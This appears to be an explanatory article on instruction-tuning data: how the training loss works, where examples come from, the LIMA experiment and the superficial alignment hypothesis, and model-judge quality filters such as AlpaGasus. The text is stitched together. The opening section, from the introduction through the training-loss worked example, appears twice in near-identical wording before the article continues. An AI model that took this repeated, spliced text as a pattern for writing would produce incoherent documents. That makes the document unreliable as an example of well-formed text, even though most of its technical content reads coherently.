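# Good Instruction-Tuning Data: How Quality Filters Work and Whether They Still Help on Synthetic Data

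## What is instruction tuning, and where do its examples come from?

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a language model to carry out requests. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and train it further on pairs of instructions and responses. The pairs may come from people, from existing text, or from another model, and those from a model are called synthetic data. Developers can now gather millions of pairs, but some are much more useful than others, so much research has gone into quality filters. These are rules or models that score every example in a pool and keep those above some threshold. It is hard to tell whether such filters beat a random draw from the same pool, and whether they still do when a model wrote the pool, partly because researchers use "quality"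 to mean several different things.

### From continuing text to answering requests

Given a question, a base model produces a likely continuation, which may or may not be an answer. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gives an example in Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (2022). Asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the company's base model GPT-3 might write similar requests about climate change and the big bang. Training text contains lists of questions, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out, so another question is a reasonable guess at what comes next. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025) describe a less obvious case in *Position*. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, so a base model may continue the word "Answer:" with a wrong option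 and an explanation of why it is wrong, which is a good prediction by the standard of its training.

InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, answered the moon-landing request with a reply that begins "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw" (Axios, *An AI to follow instructions*, 2022). To build it, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, collected hand-written responses to about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 on them (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). In the second stage, contractors ranked competing outputs, and the researchers used the rankings to train a reward model that gives each output a numerical score. In the third, they used reinforcement learning to train the tuned model to produce outputs with high scores. After all three stages, raters preferred the model to GPT-3 85% of the time. Supervised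 tuning alone did better than GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt, but worse than the finished model.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that its tuning procedure mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had, since the procedure used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. Instruction tuning itself may not even be necessary. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that models came to follow instructions in general after training on responses with no instructions attached, or on one narrow task such as writing poems from titles. If tuning mainly selects a manner of responding, a small and careful set of examples might be enough. LIMA, a well-known set of 1,000 examples, was built on that hypothesis.

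Base models have changed since then, however. The Allen Institute for AI put instruction data into the last part of pretraining for its open model family, *Olmo 3* (2025). In its test, a mix with instruction and reasoning examples beat a mix of equal size without them on every measure of the base model. So when a filter helped a base model from early 2023, that model had less exposure to instructions than many base models have today.

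### The training loss

Mechanically, little changes between pretraining and tuning. Developers join each instruction and its response into one sequence, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and the model goes on predicting the next token. What changes is which tokens count. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the standard loss as

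$$
L = -\,\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log P\left(r_i^{(j)} \mid P_i,\, r_i^{(1)}, \dots, r_i^{(j-1)}\right)}{\sum_i |R_i|}
$$

where $P_i$ is the prompt of example $i$, $R_i$ its response, $r_i^{(j)}$ the $j$-th token of that response, and $|R_i|$ the number of tokens in it. In words: take the probability that the model gives to each correct next token of the response, given the prompt and the response so far, and average the negative logarithms. The model reads the prompt, but no error in predicting the prompt adds to the loss.

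Suppose the instruction is "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and the response is "Dodoma", which splits into two tokens and an end marker. If the model gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is (1.61 + 0.11 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.65. Training adjusts the model to raise these probabilities. If they reach 0.7, 0.99 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.14. If the response were "Dar es Salaam", the same procedure would make that answer more likely. The loss doesn't measure whether a response is true, so what the model learns depends on the examples.

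*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for leaving the prompt out of the loss, which is that the model should learn to write responses and loss on prompts wastes training signal. Leaving it out is more a convention than a proven optimum. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting the instruction's tokens too. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens. On the average of five benchmarks, the standard loss was best in none of their 15 pairings of base model and dataset, and equal weights were best in one. Their best weightings beat the standard loss by 6.55% on average, though I would discount that figure, only because they were each chosen from 35 weightings using the same benchmarks that measure the gain.

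## What is instruction tuning, and where do its examples come from?

Instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning, trains a language model to carry out requests. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and train it further on pairs of instructions and responses. The pairs may come from people, existing text, or another model, and those from a model are called synthetic data. Developers can now gather millions of pairs, but the pairs vary widely in usefulness, so researchers have put considerable work into quality filters, which are rules or models that score every example in a pool and keep those above some threshold. It is hard to tell whether such filters work better than choosing at random from the same pool, and whether they still do when the pool is synthetic, partly because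 researchers use the word "quality" for several different things.

### From continuing text to answering requests

A base model responds to a question with a likely continuation, which may not be an answer. Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, gave an example in Kahn's *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (2022). The company's base model GPT-3, prompted to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, might write similar requests about climate change and the big bang. Training text contains lists of questions, as *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) points out, so another question is a reasonable guess at what comes next. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, describe a less obvious case. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake. A base model may therefore continue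 the word "Answer:" with a wrong option and an explanation of why it is wrong, which is a good prediction by the standard of its training.

InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3, answered the moon-landing request. Its reply, in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), begins, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw". Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe how they built it in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors, collected hand-written responses to about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 on them. In the second stage, contractors ranked competing outputs, and a reward model was trained on such rankings to give outputs a numerical score. In the third, reinforcement learning trained the tuned model to produce outputs with high scores. Raters preferred the finished model to GPT-3 85% of the time,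 but that figure reflects the combined effect of all three stages. The model with only supervised tuning did better than GPT-3 with a carefully written prompt and worse than the finished model.

OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) suggests that instruction tuning mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) also supports this view. It reports that models learned to follow instructions in general after training on responses with no instructions attached, or on one narrow task such as writing poems from titles. If tuning mainly selects a manner of responding, a small, carefully chosen set might be enough. This is the idea behind LIMA, a well-known set of 1,000 examples.

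However, base models have changed since the early experiments. The Allen Institute for AI added instruction data to a late phase of pretraining for its open model family, *Olmo 3* (2025). In its test, a mix with instruction and reasoning examples produced better base model results on every measure than a mix of equal size without them. The base models that filters helped in early 2023 may have seen far fewer instructions than today's base models have.

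### The training loss

Mechanically, little changes between pretraining and tuning. Developers join each instruction and its response into one sequence, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and the model goes on predicting the next token. What changes is which tokens count. Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization*, write the standard loss as

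$$
L = -\,\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j=1}^{|R_i|} \log \Pr\left(r_i^{(j)} \mid P_i,\, r_i^{(1)}, \dots, r_i^{(j-1)}\right)}{\sum_i |R_i|}
$$

where $P_i$ is the prompt of example $i$, $R_i$ its response, $r_i^{(j)}$ the $j$-th token of that response, and $|R_i|$ the number of tokens in it. In words: take the probability that the model gives to each next token of the response, given the prompt and the response so far, and average the negative logarithms. The model reads the prompt, but errors in predicting the prompt add nothing to the loss.

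Suppose the instruction is "What is the capital of Tanzania?" and the response is "Dodoma", which splits into two tokens and an end marker. If the model gives these three tokens probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8, the loss is (1.61 + 0.11 + 0.22) / 3, or about 0.65. Training raises the probabilities, and if they reach 0.7, 0.99 and 0.95, the loss falls to about 0.14. If the response were "Dar es Salaam", the same procedure would make that wrong answer more likely, because the loss doesn't measure whether a response is true.

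*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for leaving the prompt out of the loss: the model should learn to write responses, and loss on prompts wastes training signal. This is more a convention than a proven optimum. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) proposes counting the instruction's tokens too. Chatterjee and colleagues trained 525 models with different weights on prompt and response tokens, covering 15 pairings of base model and dataset. Judged by the average of five benchmarks, the standard response-only loss was never the best, and giving both kinds of token full weight was best in one pairing. Their best weightings beat the standard loss by 6.55% on average. That figure is probably too high, because it compares the best of 35 weightings, chosen on the same benchmarks that measure the gain, with a single fixed one.

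### Where the examples come from

The most direct way to get examples is to have people write them. For *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues collected 161,443 messages in 35 languages from more than 13,500 volunteers. Few projects can recruit that many volunteers, and paid work is expensive because, as *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (2026) notes, instructions cover so many domains that good responses require experts.

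Using existing text is cheaper than paying people to write new examples. A forum question and a well-liked reply already form a pair, and most of LIMA comes from sites such as Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. Researchers have also taken datasets built for older language-processing tasks and added a written instruction to each task, as in the Flan collection. Because this material wasn't produced to train an assistant, it can work less well for that purpose. Ouyang and colleagues tuned GPT-3 on about a million Flan examples, and that model did slightly worse on requests from OpenAI's customers than the model tuned on 13,000 demonstrations.

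Models are the third source, and the standard example is *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023). The Stanford team started with 175 instruction-response pairs written by people and used some of them as examples in prompts asking text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model, to write more. This produced 52,000 pairs for less than $500. Training LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, on these pairs took three hours and cost less than $100. Five of the authors then compared Alpaca's answers with text-davinci-003's without knowing which was which, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89.

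That test was small, and its judges had a stake in the result. Still, the method's low price drew attention, and many researchers first tried their filters on the Alpaca set because it was public, cheap to train on and visibly flawed. Alpaca's answers were short, like those of text-davinci-003. When asked for the capital of Tanzania, it wrongly answered Dar es Salaam, though the error may have come from the base model as easily as from the data.

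These sources have since become harder to separate. *FineInstructions* (2026) fits about 18 million instruction templates, drawn from real user queries, to human-written documents, producing billions of synthetic pairs. The tuning mix for Olmo 3 has 2,152,112 prompts. About 302,000 come from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with chatbots, about 90,000 from Flan, and only 7,132 from OpenAssistant. Models generated the roughly 228,000 examples of tool use. The developers also replaced responses from older models with new ones from GPT-4.1, so a person's request often comes with a model's reply. Almost all such pipelines filter their own output, which makes it harder to test whether another filter helps.

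### How researchers compare tuned models

To compare two training sets, researchers tune the same base model on each and test the resulting models. Some benchmarks have answers that a program can check. MMLU has about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, GSM has grade-school mathematics problems, and IFEval has instructions that a script can check, such as a required length. These tests are easy to run and repeat, but researchers can learn little from them about how well a model handles open requests, such as those for advice or a story.

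Human preference is the natural standard for judging answers to open requests. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) explains that on Chatbot Arena, a user asks two anonymous models a question and votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. Votes are slow to collect, and people disagree. The contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

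Most studies of filters therefore use a model judge, a language model prompted to grade a response or compare two. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) provided the basis for this practice by finding that strong judges agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other. Studies usually summarize the judge's verdicts as a win rate. On every prompt, the judge compares the tuned model's response with one from the same comparison model. A win counts 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0, and the win rate is the average. AlpacaEval does this on 805 prompts.

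These methods can rank the same training sets in very different orders. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on twelve sets separately. Some of their scores, all in percent:

| Tuning set | Source of the responses | MMLU | GSM | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | – | 42.3 | 14.5 | – |
| Flan V2 | Existing datasets | 50.6 | 20.0 | 3.2 |
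| Open Assistant 1 | Volunteers | 43.3 | 15.0 | 58.1 |
| Self-Instruct | GPT-3 | 30.4 | 11.0 | 5.0 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 45.0 | 9.5 | 21.9 |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 46.9 | 16.5 | 63.1 |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 49.3 | 27.0 | 70.5 |

Of the twelve sets, Flan V2 gave the best MMLU score and the worst win rate. The judge's bias toward long answers may partly explain this difference, and that bias matters a great deal for filters that favour length.

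Win rates are also less precise than their decimals suggest. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, ran one judge repeatedly on identical responses to 500 prompts. The overall score moved by about one point, but 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed. This is a bigger problem for a filter that keeps or drops each example based on a single verdict than for a comparison of two models. Results also depend on the comparison model. Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, tried 22 comparison models, and with one of their judges the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena ranged from 0.32 to 0.58. They calculate that detecting a 55-to-45 edge between two models takes about 1,000 prompts, even with a well-chosen comparison model. A two-point gain over random selection on AlpacaEval is therefore very weak evidence that a filter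 works.

### Three meanings of quality

When researchers call data "high-quality", they may mean that each response does what the instruction asks and contains no errors. A careful reader can check this without training a model.

They may instead mean that an example is useful for training, which depends on its effect on a model. A one-letter answer to a long multiple-choice question can be correct and still teach little. Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026), in *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, define quality this way. They sorted examples by four simple measures, split each ordering into three parts with equal numbers of tokens, and trained a separate model on each part, for 48 runs in all. The most reliable predictor of usefulness was the ratio of response length to prompt length. This is not surprising, because at equal total length, examples with longer responses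 contain more tokens that count toward the loss. The evidence is clearer for how well the models predicted held-out text than for judges' scores, where the groups overlapped heavily. Each run also used a single random seed.

Higher-quality responses can be less useful as training examples. *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) compared 20 teacher models by training five small student models on their responses to the same instructions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was a better teacher than the 405-billion-parameter version. The paper attributes this to a poor fit between teacher and student, but it measured performance by the students' win rates as scored by a judge, a method with its own biases.

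Finally, "quality" may describe a whole training set. A set would be terrible if it contained only copies of one example, however good, and Han and Huang (2026) observe in *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* that real collections contain a lot of redundancy. Balance also matters. When the Olmo 3 developers added mathematics examples to a base mix of 100,000 examples, the model's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 6.6 to 14.2, but its IFEval score fell from 61.7 to 54.0. This could happen even if nothing was wrong with any of the added examples. Many filters score examples one at a time, for correctness or estimated usefulness, but the experiments that test these filters measure how the whole set affects a model.

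### What is at stake in choosing

The most obvious reason to select examples is cost. *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a tuning mix of about 3.16 million examples and 1.83 billion tokens for a model with only 0.3 billion parameters, and even tokens that add nothing take computing time. Scoring the examples also costs money, so a filter is worthwhile only if it saves enough on training or improves the model enough to justify that expense.

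Instruction tuning can damage a model's abilities. Tuning LLaMA on the Self-Instruct data cut its MMLU score from 42.3 to 30.4, while tuning it on Alpaca's data raised its MMLU score slightly but lowered its mathematics score. The choice of responses can matter more than the choice of instructions. GPT4-Alpaca has the same number of examples as Alpaca but takes its responses from GPT-4, and the win rate rose from 21.9% with Alpaca to 63.1% with GPT4-Alpaca.

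The examples also shape the model's behaviour, including how long its answers are, what it refuses and whose judgement it reflects. OpenAI acknowledged that its procedure fitted InstructGPT to the preferences of the contractors who wrote the demonstrations and the researchers who instructed them, and that any broader group might not share those preferences. Filtering adds another influence, because whoever writes the rule or picks the judge decides which ways of answering stay in the data.

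## Can a thousand carefully chosen examples be enough?

In May 2023, Meta AI and its university partners published *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the best-known attempt to find out how few examples a model needs. They tuned a LLaMA base model with 65 billion parameters on exactly 1,000 examples, without reinforcement learning. In a large share of comparisons, people judged its answers at least as good as those of the commercial chatbots of the day. The experiment is better evidence that few examples can be enough than that choosing them carefully matters, because the researchers never compared their main model with one tuned on 1,000 random examples from the same sites.

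### Gathering the examples

The researchers wanted varied prompts, but responses in one consistent style, that of a helpful assistant. The examples came from these sources:

| Source | Examples | Average response length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, science and technology | 200 | 523 |
| Stack Exchange, other subjects | 200 | 530 |
| wikiHow | 200 | 1,811 |
| Reddit writing prompts | 150 | 274 |
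| Super-Natural Instructions | 50 | 92 |
| The researchers themselves | 200 | 334 |

The researchers used readers' votes to filter for quality on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense on their own, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. They dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters, longer than 4,096, written in the first person, or dependent on other answers. For each wikiHow example, they sampled a category and then an article from it, using the title as the prompt and the text as the response. Popular replies on Reddit are often jokes, so they chose short stories and poems by hand from a creative-writing forum there. They took 50 more examples from a collection of older language tasks, such as summarization, and wrote the last 200 responses themselves, usually acknowledging the question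 before answering it. The set also has 13 harmful or toxic prompts, with responses that refuse at least in part and explain why.

The mix is less balanced by tokens than it looks. The wikiHow articles are so long that they make up about half of all the response text, and the standard loss weights every response token equally.

Training ran for 15 epochs, or passes over the data. The loss on held-out text got worse during training even as the responses improved, so the researchers picked the final version of the model by hand, using 50 development prompts.

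### The human comparisons

In the main test, crowd workers compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of five other systems. They rated LIMA's response as equal or better 43% of the time against GPT-4, 46% against Anthropic's Claude, 58% against Google's Bard and 65% against text-davinci-003, the OpenAI model that wrote the Alpaca data. These figures include ties, so raters preferred GPT-4's response on the other 57% of prompts.

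The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated half excellent and found that six failed to meet the prompt's requirements. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts, but to only six of the ten with malicious intent. Most of the 300 test prompts came from a second group of the paper's authors, who had been in contact with the group that wrote the training prompts. The researchers acknowledge that this contact gave the two groups some shared assumptions, so the test may have suited LIMA better than requests from strangers would have.

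Only the fifth comparison used the same base model. The researchers tuned LLaMA 65B on all 52,000 Alpaca examples, and raters tended to prefer LIMA. But the two sets differ in size, response length and who wrote the responses, so it's hard to know how much the careful selection helped. Full Alpaca is also a fairly weak baseline, since *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) found that its 1,000 longest responses alone made a better training set, though still not as good as LIMA.

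### Quality, diversity and quantity

Zhou and colleagues ran separate experiments to find out why so few examples worked. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, which trained more stably on 2,000 examples than on 1,000. ChatGPT graded the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 6.

One test of quality compared 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with 2,000 from the same sites that had no quality or style filter. The unfiltered set is close to a proper random baseline, and the filtered set beat it by half a point. That is real evidence for filtering human-written data, but it's unclear which part of the filter helped, because the rules select for votes, length and an impersonal style together. The grading instructions also reward detail and describe a top-graded response as using headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A filter that removes short answers would probably score well under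 those instructions even if it did nothing for accuracy.

To test the effect of diversity, Zhou and colleagues compared the filtered Stack Exchange set with 2,000 wikiHow articles. The wikiHow responses are well written, but the prompts are all "how to" questions, and the model tuned on them scored significantly lower. The two sites also differ in other ways, as the researchers acknowledge, so the result can't be attributed to diversity alone.

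Quantity seemed to matter least. The grades stayed roughly flat as the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples increased up to 16-fold. But this result comes from one data source and one general measure of helpfulness, so it doesn't rule out gains in mathematics or programming that the grader would miss.

However, small additions of the right kind made a big difference. LIMA's 1,000 examples included no conversations with more than one turn, and the model failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 dialogues and retrained it, it failed on 1 of 46. In another test, adding six examples with formatting requirements greatly improved the model's answers to prompts that asked for a particular structure. One of those prompts asked for a marketing plan, although no training example was a marketing plan.

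### The superficial alignment hypothesis

Zhou and colleagues explained these results with their superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's "knowledge and capabilities are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment (instruction tuning and any preference training that follows) teaches "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". On this view, a base model already has nearly all the knowledge and skills it needs to answer, and tuning mainly teaches it what an answer should look like.

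The 30 dialogues fit this idea well, since a model probably couldn't learn to converse from so few examples unless it had mostly learned already. But LIMA's success doesn't prove the hypothesis. Raters judged whole responses to mostly open-ended requests, and a model could do well on those while still having a lot to learn about mathematics.

Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) looked for more direct evidence in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*. They had a tuned model answer 1,000 prompts, always choosing its most probable token. At each position, they gave the base model the same prompt and the answer so far, then checked how highly it ranked the token the tuned model had chosen. When they compared Llama 2 with its chat version, the base model's first choice matched the chat model's token 77.7% of the time, and that token was among the base model's top three 92.2% of the time. Most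 of the tokens the models disagreed on concerned style or caution, such as "However", "Thank" and "cannot", and the models disagreed most often near the start of a response. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites similar findings from work on safety training.

These percentages make the two models look more alike than they are. The base model always had the tuned model's answer up to that point, and continuing a good answer is easier than starting one. In an answer of 250 tokens, 7.8% is about 20 tokens, and one of them may determine whether the model refuses or which method it uses to solve a problem.

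Lin and colleagues then tried to do without tuning. Their method, URIAL, puts a general description of a good assistant and three carefully styled examples before each request, using about 1,000 tokens. GPT-4 and ChatGPT graded the responses from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and engagement. With URIAL, the base model Mistral 7B averaged 4.63, against 4.44 for its official tuned version. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 with URIAL also scored slightly higher than its chat version, but the 7-billion-parameter one scored lower. The open models in the test were weak at programming and mathematics, with or without URIAL.

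This apparently strong support for the hypothesis did not hold up well on newer models. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested URIAL on MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that a model judge scores out of 10. Llama 3 8B scored 5.75 with URIAL, while its official tuned version scored 7.86. The base version of GPT-4 scored 6.50 with URIAL, while the official version scored 8.99. These official versions had usually gone through preference training as well, so the gap isn't due to instruction tuning alone. URIAL did especially badly on second turns, probably because its examples have only one turn.

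Zhao and colleagues also found that much of URIAL's success came from the settings used to generate text. With those settings, which include always taking the most probable token, Mistral 7B scored 6.61 on first turns with no examples and 7.00 with URIAL. Base models can apparently follow many instructions without being shown examples, which supports the hypothesis but also means that less of URIAL's performance is due to its three examples.

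Another of their experiments separates style from content. When they gave Mistral the three URIAL answers without the questions, it scored 6.94, almost the same as with both. It scored 6.24 when they paired each question with a random answer from the same category, and 4.13 when the answer came from an unrelated category and so also had the wrong style. Style was therefore very important here. But content mattered too, because with six examples instead of three, Mistral scored 4.63 with random answers from the right category and 7.43 with the correct ones.

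### Where more examples keep helping

The main challenge to the hypothesis came from Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*. They tuned models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of up to 10,000 examples for mathematics, programming, instruction following and questions that require several steps. Scores rose roughly as a power law,

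$$
P \propto D^{1/b}
$$

where $P$ is accuracy, $D$ is the number of examples and $b$ is a constant fitted to each model and task. Under this law, every doubling of the data multiplies accuracy by the same factor, $2^{1/b}$. If $b$ were 4, a model that scored 40% after 1,000 examples would score about 48% after 2,000. The law can't hold forever, since accuracy stops at 100%, but the scores kept rising well beyond the point where LIMA's grades had levelled off. The pattern was less regular for instruction following, which is closest to what LIMA measured.

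To see what the extra examples taught, Raghavendra and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the models' mistakes. Formatting errors fell quickly and levelled off after about 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the training set grew.

They also tuned Llama 3 8B on LIMA and, separately, on 1,000 examples from the training half of GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark. The LIMA model solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics model solved 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared the two models' responses using LIMA's own judging prompt, it preferred the LIMA model's 84.4% of the time and the mathematics model's 0.24% of the time. This seriously weakens any claim about small sets that relies only on win rates. Both training sets had 1,000 examples, however, so the result shows that the content of a small set matters, not that small sets are inadequate.

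Their last experiment, on whether tuning can add knowledge, is less convincing. They taught models 100 news events from after the models' training data ended. A model already tuned on multi-step questions then answered 81% of direct questions about the events correctly, compared with 65% for the base model. But the tuned model had answered 32% of these questions correctly before it saw any of the events, compared with 8% for the base model, so some of its advantage may come from being better at guessing or at answering in the expected form.

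Part of the dispute is about words, because "knowledge", "capabilities" and "format" have no agreed meaning. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, propose to measure how much information a model needs to be given before it performs a task well:

$$
C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\,\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}
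$$

Here $\theta$ is the pretrained model, $T$ a task and $\delta$ a target score. $P$ is any program that can use the model, and its length includes any prompt, training examples or new weights it contains, in compressed form. $C$ is the length of the shortest program that reaches the target. The hypothesis is that access to a pretrained model makes $C$ small for many hard tasks.

Some target scores need only a very small program. The base models that Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested scored between 2.6% and 29.6% on GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. The researchers mostly used checkpoints from the first stage of pretraining, before Olmo 3's developers add instruction data, so that data can't explain the result. A program of about 150 kilobytes raised the score only to 78.4%, and their largest programs did not do much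 better. The 3-billion-parameter SmolLM3 needed more than 6 gigabytes to reach its best score.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues argue that this reconciles the two sides, since a model can reach a good score with a little information but needs far more to reach the best possible score. That seems right, but it makes the hypothesis much weaker. They don't say how short the program or how high the score must be for tuning to count as superficial, so almost any result could fit the hypothesis. Because nobody can compute the shortest program, their figures are only upper limits on its length.

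### How far small sets go now

Nobody had run LIMA's missing comparison by 2025, but Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) ran something close to it in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*. They cut ten datasets to 1,000 examples each, sampling at random from the larger ones, and tuned 12 base models of roughly 7 billion parameters on each dataset. LIMA gave no substantial advantage over random samples of Alpaca or UltraChat, both of which were written by models. In further tests with three of the base models, 20,000 examples were not consistently better than 1,000.

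So a small set can be enough for many purposes, but people may not need to choose it as carefully as LIMA's examples were chosen. However, only two of the 12 benchmarks tested open requests, where LIMA's style should help most. The other ten measured things like mathematics and factual knowledge. The random samples also came from different pools than LIMA did, so the study compares datasets and doesn't test whether a filter beats random selection from the same pool.

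The pool from which examples are drawn clearly matters. Zhao and colleagues tuned models on random samples from two model-written sets, SkillMix and Evol-Instruct. Models tuned on SkillMix, which GPT-4-Turbo helped build around combinations of skills, did better at every size tested. The gap was smaller for Llama 3.1 8B than for the older Mistral 7B, possibly because a stronger base model depends less on its tuning data.

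For narrow tasks, a small random sample often gives most of the benefit of the full dataset. In *Less Data Approximates More* (2026), 100 random examples recovered 90% to 98% of the accuracy that full supervised training gave on specialist benchmarks, although the method didn't rely on supervised examples alone. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) reports that a quarter of the data brought most of the improvement on a task of extracting shared and conflicting information. But a sample can also be too small. In *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026), a random tenth of the data left models worse than the base model on two of four datasets, where a tenth was about 62 and 220 examples. It helped on the two larger datasets, where a tenth was 500 examples.

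Results on harder tasks conflict. *LIMO* (2025) extends LIMA's claim to mathematical reasoning with hundreds of examples, and *LIMI* (2025) extends it to agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. LIMI's model scored 73.5% on the AgencyBench benchmark after training on 78 examples, well ahead of models trained on 10,000. The training sets differed in both size and the care that went into them, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. In *SWE-Master* (2026), by contrast, the share of software problems that an agent solved rose from 6.2% to 57.8% as its training set grew to 60,000 examples, and the gains only began to level off after 48,000. This may be because a model that starts at 6.2% has more to learn than style.

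The number of passes over the data complicates all these comparisons, because LIMA's model saw each of its examples several times. For long reasoning, *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that repeating fewer examples worked better than using more examples once, for the same number of training steps. But repetition can damage other abilities. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a model whose IFEval score fell from 0.73 after two passes over one narrow dataset to 0.34 after eight. It recommends using fresh examples where possible.

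Developers of general-purpose models use far more than 1,000 examples. The first tuning phase in *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) uses about 2.9 million, and a second phase adds 512,000 that target the model's mistakes. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes filtering 2,268,178 reasoning examples for sound structure, reliable answers and useful reasoning, which left 1,307,175. At that scale, the filter removes the worst 42% instead of picking out the best few, and nobody can read every example by hand, as was possible with LIMA.

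## Can a model grade the quality of training examples?

When a pool of examples is too large for people to read, developers use models to grade it. The grader may be a large language model with a grading prompt, a smaller model trained on the large one's grades, or a reward model. All three can find many of the blank, wrong or irrelevant responses. They are much less reliable at telling which of two decent examples will help a model more, and in some experiments the examples with the highest grades made a worse training set than a random sample.

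### Prompting a judge

A prompted judge needs no training. The developer gives it a grading prompt containing an instruction and its response, and it returns a score, often with an explanation. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to all 52,002 Alpaca pairs. The researchers prompted ChatGPT to rate the accuracy of each response from 0 to 5, giving the score on its own line and then explaining it. After looking at the distribution of scores, they set the threshold at 4.5, which left 9,229 pairs, or 17.75% of the set.

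They then tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the remaining pairs. GPT-4 compared these models' answers to 730 requests from four test sets with those of models tuned on all of Alpaca. It judged every pair of answers in both orders, because judges tend to favour an answer for its position. The filtered models did better on all four test sets and also beat models tuned on 9,000 random Alpaca pairs. Three people compared the larger filtered model with the larger full-Alpaca model on 160 of the requests. By majority vote, the filtered model won 63, tied 64 and lost 33. Training the smaller model took 14 minutes instead of 80 and cost $4.78 instead of $27.31, though these figures leave out the cost of grading.

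The advantage over random choice was much smaller on benchmarks with fixed answers. On four of them, the 7-billion-parameter model tuned on filtered data beat the one tuned on randomly chosen data by 0.15 to 1.87 points. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 problems, the gain was one problem. On MMLU, the model tuned on all of Alpaca scored 40.86, ahead of the filtered-data model's 38.78.

Lowering the threshold to 4.0 kept about 39,000 pairs and removed most of the benefit. Filtering also helped when Chen and colleagues used Claude 2 as the judge, when they had the judge rate helpfulness instead of accuracy, and when they filtered Dolly, a set of 15,000 human-written pairs.

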